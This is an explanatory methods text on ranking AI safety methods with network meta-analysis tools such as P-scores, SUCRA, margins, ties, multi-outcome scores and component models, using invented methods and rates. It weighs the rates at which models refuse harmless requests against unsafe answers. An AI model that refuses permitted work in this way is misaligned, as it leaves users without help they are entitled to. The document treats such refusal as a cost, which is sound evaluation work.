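| Question | Which method most reduces compliance with harmful requests, on average over six benchmarks? |
| Comparator | The same 8-billion-parameter model without a safety method |
| Effects | A against B: odds ratio 0.80 (95% interval 0.54 to 1.19). The appendix lists all pairs |
| Order | A, B, C, D by P-score |
| Precision of the order | POTH 0.88 for all four and 0.70 for the top three. Equally good methods would average 0.39 and 0.37 |
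| Rank confidence intervals | A, B and C: 1 to 3. D: 4. Simultaneous, 95% |
| What the intervals cover | New questions like those in the six benchmarks, but not new training runs or base models |
| Rank on a new benchmark | A: 1 to 4, with a guarantee of at least 66% |
| Timing | One analysis, after a number of questions fixed in advance |
| Claim chosen in advance | A, B and C all beat D: probability above 99.9% |
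| Who ran the tests | A's developers, who also tuned B, C and D |
| Confidence in the ranking | Low, because nobody independent has repeated the tests |

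## Should one choose the top-ranked method?

The top-ranked method may be a bad choice. Suppose method A is certain to leave 10% of answers unsafe, while method C leaves 2% unsafe with probability 0.55 and 40% with probability 0.45. C is more likely to be the better method, so it ranks first on the probability of being best and, with only two methods, on SUCRA. But its expected unsafe rate is 0.55 × 2% + 0.45 × 40% = 19.1%, almost twice A's.

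Ranks show which method wins but not by how much. C either wins by 8 percentage points or loses by 30. If its unsafe rate in the bad case were 11% instead of 40%, both metrics would stay the same, but its expected unsafe rate would be about 6% and C would be a sensible choice.

### Different losses lead to different choices

Decision theorists start with a loss, a number that expresses how bad it is to choose a particular method if the true effects turn out a certain way. They then choose the method with the lowest expected loss. Apsemidis, Mavridis and Demiris (2025), in *Network Meta Analysis of Mean Survival*, show which loss leads to which choice:

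- If every choice except the best one is equally bad, choose the method with the highest probability of being best.
- If the loss is the regret, meaning the gap between the chosen method and the best one, choose the method with the best expected result.
- If the loss is the square of the regret, large mistakes count for much more than small ones.

The probability of being best is therefore the right criterion for someone who would mind choosing a method 0.1 points worse than the best as much as choosing one 30 points worse, but few developers would mind the two equally.

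Now add a method B, which leaves 4% of answers unsafe with probability 0.9 and 30% with probability 0.1, independently of C.

| Criterion | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being best | 4.5% | 40.5% | 55% | C |
| SUCRA | 27.5% | 67.5% | 55% | B |
| Expected unsafe rate | 10% | 6.6% | 19.1% | B |
| Expected squared regret | 50 | 63 | 565 | A |
| Worst possible unsafe rate | 10% | 30% | 40% | A |
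| Probability of at most 3% unsafe | 0% | 0% | 55% | C |
| Probability of at most 10% unsafe | 100% | 90% | 55% | A |

A has the lowest SUCRA but is the best choice for a developer who can't accept a rate above 10%. But choosing by the worst case ignores how likely that case is. A method with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving 11% unsafe would lose to A even if it otherwise left none. Normal distributions have no worst case, so in practice a developer would have to set a limit on, say, the worst 5% of possibilities.

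A threshold probability makes sense if there is a real threshold, such as a legal limit. Otherwise it can give odd results, because it ignores how far a method's result is above or below the threshold. Ades and colleagues give an example of three treatments with expected benefits of 1, 2 and 3. The weakest is almost certain to do some good and the other two each have a 97.7% chance, so ranking by the probability of any benefit puts the weakest first. If the threshold is more ambitious than the expected result, more uncertainty raises a treatment's score, which is why C comes first at 3% in the table.

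Ades and colleagues explain that an organisation making many decisions can ignore the uncertainty in each one, because good and bad luck average out, but that caution is reasonable for a decision made once. For AI developers, whether luck averages out depends on the source of the uncertainty. If C's result varied independently across a thousand deployments, the overall unsafe rate would be close to 19.1%. If C's true average is unknown, either every deployment will have a rate of 2% or every deployment will have a rate of 40%. A developer who serves millions of users with one model can't rely on averaging in that case.

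Ades and colleagues propose a cautious criterion, the loss-adjusted expected value. It is a treatment's expected advantage over the standard option minus the expected loss from choosing the treatment when it is worse. If the advantage is normally distributed with a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2.3 halves the score and one of 3.6 reduces it to zero. The penalty was mild in ten networks behind British clinical guidelines, where it removed between zero and three of the treatments that expected value alone would have recommended.

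The developer may also be able to run another test before choosing. In the original example with only A and C, a test that revealed C's true unsafe rate would let the developer use C if the rate was 2% and A otherwise. The expected unsafe rate would then be 0.55 × 2% + 0.45 × 10% = 5.6%, compared with 10% for choosing A immediately. This improvement of 4.4 percentage points is the expected value of perfect information, which is the upper limit on the expected improvement from any test of C. It is large enough here to justify a serious attempt to test C.

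### The smallest difference that matters

Many differences between methods are too small to affect a choice. Medical researchers therefore define the smallest difference that would make a patient or doctor prefer one treatment to another. For a safety method, the smallest difference that matters depends on how severe the harm is and how often people use the model. An odds ratio of 1.25 can mean that about 0.10% of one method's answers are unsafe, compared with 0.08% of another's, which is a difference of 200 answers in a million. That difference may be negligible if the unsafe answers are mildly rude, but not if they give instructions for a weapon.

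Mavridis, Porcher and colleagues (2019), in *Extensions of the probabilistic ranking metrics of competing treatments in network meta‐analysis*, build the margin into the P-score. Instead of the probability that method *i* beats method *j*, they calculate the probability that it wins by more than a margin *m*:

*P*ᵢⱼ = Φ((*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ − *m*) / *s*ᵢⱼ).

The rest of the calculation stays the same. The four methods from the previous section have log odds ratios of −1.22, −1.00, −0.80 and −0.10 against the base model, with a standard error of 0.20 for every difference. With a margin equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.25, A's P-score falls from 95% to 78%, B's from 66% to 49% and C's from 39% to 34%, while D's stays at 0%. The average falls from 50% to 40% because neither method in a pair counts as better when they differ by less than the margin.

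Mavridis and colleagues applied this to 212 trials of 15 antipsychotic drugs and placebo. Most of the differences between the less effective drugs became negligible once the margin reached 0.1 standard deviations of the symptom score. At a margin of 0.3, only clozapine and amisulpride still had above-average P-scores.

Requiring this kind of margin can favour poorly tested methods rather than penalise them. If a method's estimate is identical to its competitor's, its chance of winning by the margin above is about 1% with a standard error of 0.1 and 33% with a standard error of 0.5. Evrenoglou and colleagues expect the margin to leave the order of treatments unchanged, but the first version of their paper contains a counterexample. Among 18 antidepressants, escitalopram led bupropion by 0.83 to 0.79 on the ordinary P-score, but with a margin, bupropion, whose rank was less certain, led by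 0.53 to 0.49.

### A ranking that allows ties

Evrenoglou and colleagues use the margin differently. They first apply a treatment-choice criterion to classify every pairwise estimate as a preference or a tie. If the smallest worthwhile odds ratio is 1.25, the range of equivalence runs from 0.80 to 1.25. Two treatments tie if the estimate is inside this range, or if its confidence interval extends beyond the range on both sides. Otherwise, the treatment with the better estimate is preferred.

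They then analyse the results like those of a sports tournament, with a Bradley–Terry model extended to allow draws. Each treatment has an "ability" ψ, and

probability that X beats Y = ψ(X) / [ψ(X) + ψ(Y) + ν√(ψ(X)ψ(Y))],

where ν reflects how common ties are. If two treatments have abilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and ν is 1, the stronger one wins with probability 57%, the weaker one wins with probability 14%, and they tie with probability 29%. The model chooses the abilities that best fit all the preferences and ties, and the abilities give the ranking.

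A larger margin can dissolve a league table. Here is what the criterion does to the same four methods:

| Smallest odds ratio that matters | Preferences among the six pairs |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | A over C; A, B and C over D |
| 1.6 | A, B and C over D |
| 2.2 | A and B over D |
| 3.1 | None |

In the last row, the model can't produce a ranking, and Evrenoglou and colleagues regard that as the correct result. They found that 21 of 174 published medical networks also couldn't be ranked, using a margin of 1.25. In the antidepressant network, with a margin of 1.20, only 32% of the 153 comparisons gave a preference.

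The ranking depends heavily on the details of the criterion. The first version of the paper, from 2024, applied a stricter rule to each study separately, and 165 of 185 results were ties. Vortioxetine, which only one trial had tested, came ninth. The final version applies the criterion to the estimates from the whole network, and vortioxetine shares second place.

Like a wide rank interval, a tie can mean either that two methods are almost equally good or that nobody has tested them enough. Ades and colleagues found that a rule from the GRADE working group does not distinguish these cases. The rule starts with the treatments that clearly beat the standard option and promotes any that also clearly beat at least one of the others. It repeats this step until no treatment in the top group clearly beats another, then recommends the group. If only a leader and one rival pass the first step, the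 rule may reject a well-tested rival because the leader clearly beats it, yet recommend an uncertain rival with the same expected benefit alongside the leader. A league table would have the same fault if it declared every method "not significantly worse than the leader" a joint winner.

Ades and colleagues avoid this in two stages. They first keep the treatments that are better than the standard option, then recommend all those whose expected result is within the margin of the best. The developer can then choose from this shortlist on other grounds. *Network Meta-analysis to Synthesize Evidence for Decision Making in Cardiovascular Research* suggests favouring whichever treatment is easier or cheaper when the benefits and risks are similar.

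### Several outcomes at once

A safety method can reduce unsafe answers and still be a bad choice, because it may also make the model refuse harmless requests, lose other abilities or cost more to run. It is tempting to calculate a SUCRA for each outcome and average them. Consider three invented methods whose order on each outcome is certain:

| Method | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | SUCRA for safety | SUCRA for refusals | Average SUCRA |
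|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.0% | 40% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Y | 5.2% | 3% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Z | 15% | 2% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The averages are equal, but most developers would choose Y, which is nearly as good as the best method on both outcomes. Averaging treats X's lead of 0.2 points in safety as equal to Y's lead of 37 points in refusals. It also gives less influence to an imprecisely measured outcome, because its SUCRA values will be closer to 50%. And if two outcomes measure nearly the same thing, averaging counts that thing twice.

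Mavridis and colleagues extend the P-score to measure how likely a treatment is to beat each competitor on every outcome at once. The calculation requires an assumption about how the outcomes are correlated. Clozapine had a P-score of 99% for reducing symptoms. Adding the share of patients who stopped treatment lowered it to 85%, and adding weight gain lowered it to 14%. Amisulpride had the highest P-score for all three outcomes together, at 56%. In an analysis of symptoms and weight alone, clozapine overtook amisulpride only when patients would tolerate an extra weight gain of about 0.65 standard deviations.

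Requiring a win on every outcome is too strict when benefits and harms go together. *Identifying compromise solutions across multiple treatment benefit-harm profiles in multivariate network meta-analysis* examines a network of antidepressants with five outcomes, in which most drug classes had joint scores close to zero. The paper instead uses an algorithm called VIKOR, which combines the weighted average of a treatment's shortfalls from a perfect SUCRA with its largest weighted shortfall on any single outcome. If no treatment is clearly ahead, the algorithm returns a set of compromise options. For the antidepressants, it selected low-dose SARI drugs and the herbal remedy Hypericum, which did well on all five outcomes.

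With equal weights, the largest-shortfall measure would correctly favour Y in the table. But VIKOR is calculated from SUCRA values here, so its result would be the same whether Y was nearly as good as the best method or nearly as bad as the worst. For example, every SUCRA in the table would stay the same if Y left 14.9% of answers unsafe and refused 39% of harmless requests.

A multi-criteria analysis for a real decision should therefore start with the outcomes in natural units. It also needs explicit trade-offs. Saying that safety is "twice as important" as helpfulness isn't enough, because it doesn't specify how much of one is worth how much of the other. Suppose the model receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful:

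| Method | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 39,600 |
| Y | 52 | 2,970 |
| Z | 150 | 1,980 |

Y is better than Z if preventing one unsafe answer is worth more than about 10 extra refusals, and X is better than Y only if it is worth more than about 18,000. The developer doesn't need to know the exact number, because Y is the best choice anywhere between those two values. The choice depends on the mix of requests, so a company with different users might choose differently.

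Costs can be included in the same way. Apsemidis and colleagues use the net benefit, which is the health gain multiplied by what the decision-maker would pay for one unit of it, minus the cost. A filter that costs $2,000 more than its rival per million answers and prevents 100 more unsafe ones is worth the extra money if preventing each unsafe answer is worth more than $20. It may be easier to handle lost capability by setting a minimum standard for capability, as some unlearning researchers do to exclude badly damaged models.

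Ades and colleagues object to combined rankings with arbitrary weights, partly because drug makers and patients need consistent rules. That is a good reason to publish the trade-offs and set them before seeing the results, but not to avoid them, since anyone who chooses between X, Y and Z makes a trade-off.

Missing outcomes are a further difficulty. In a network of treatments for knee arthritis, 51 studies reported pain but only 26 reported disability. *Identifying compromise solutions* analysed both outcomes together, so that the pain results could inform the disability results. This raised aquatic exercise's score for disability from 52% to 69%. Reviewers of safety methods could do the same where papers report unsafe answers but not refusals of harmless requests. But if researchers left out the refusals because the results were poor, the joint analysis could make the method look better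 than it is.

### The case for using the best estimate

Developers can still rank methods. A company about to release a model must either apply a method or release the base model unchanged, which may be the worst option. If the loss is proportional to the number of unsafe answers, the company should choose the method with the lowest expected number, even if its lead is far from statistically significant. Salanti and colleagues also accept that decision theory can justify ranking by point estimates.

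Different metrics also often lead to the same shortlist. For each of the ten guideline networks, Ades and colleagues counted the treatments that expected value would recommend, then took that many from the top of the SUCRA ranking. The two lists matched in all ten networks. Ranking by the probability of being best gave the same list in six.

The estimate has to be on the right scale, though. Meta-analysts usually average log odds, but harm depends on the number of unsafe answers. C's two possible rates, 2% and 40%, have log odds of −3.89 and −0.41. Their weighted average is −2.32, which converts to a rate of 8.9%. This makes C look better than A, whose rate is 10%, although C's expected unsafe rate is 19.1%. Developers should convert the possible effects into rates before averaging them, using a realistic rate for their own base model.

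They should also check how easily bias could change the decision. In *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016) calculate how large the bias in each comparison would have to be to change the recommendation, and what the new recommendation would be. Among the four methods with log odds ratios, A leads B by 0.22. If A's developers ran the tests and overstated its effect by more than that, B would be the better choice. Earlier sections showed that judges and tuning can easily cause errors of that size, so this lead is fragile. A's lead over D is much safer because the bias would have to exceed 1.12 to reverse it.

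### The best combination may not contain the best two methods

Developers can combine methods, for example by training a model to refuse harmful requests and also filtering its answers. A ranking of single methods doesn't show which combination works best.

Suppose a base model gives 100 unsafe answers on a test. One kind of refusal training prevents 60 of them, another kind prevents 55, and a filter prevents 30. If both kinds of training prevent 50 of the same answers, using them together prevents 65. If the filter and the better kind of training prevent only five of the same answers, using them together prevents 85. The best pair therefore includes the filter, even though it ranks last on its own.

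Component network meta-analysis is designed for treatments that consist of several parts. Instead of treating every combination as a separate treatment, it estimates an effect for each component. Five methods have 31 possible combinations, counting each method alone, but the simplest model needs only five effects. It assumes that effects add up:

effect of training plus filter = effect of training + effect of filter.

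A study that compares training plus a filter with the filter alone then provides evidence about training. Shared components can also connect studies that have no complete treatment in common, and the model can predict the effect of an untested combination.

These advantages depend on the additive assumption. If training has a log odds ratio of −0.8 and the filter −1.0, the model predicts −1.8 for both together. That would reduce an unsafe rate of 20% to about 4%. If the two mostly prevent the same unsafe answers, the combined effect might be only −1.1, which leaves almost 8% unsafe. Analysts can add an interaction term for the difference, here +0.7, but estimating it requires studies of the combination as well as of each method alone.

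Safety methods may often interact, especially if they change the same model. Later training can undo earlier training, so the order in which developers apply the methods may matter. Africa and Mani's experiments suggest that consistency training reinforces some kinds of behaviour a model already has. If so, its effect would depend on the model's earlier training. Side effects can also add up. Two methods that each cause a tolerable number of unnecessary refusals may cause too many together, so a developer should test the combination before relying on it.
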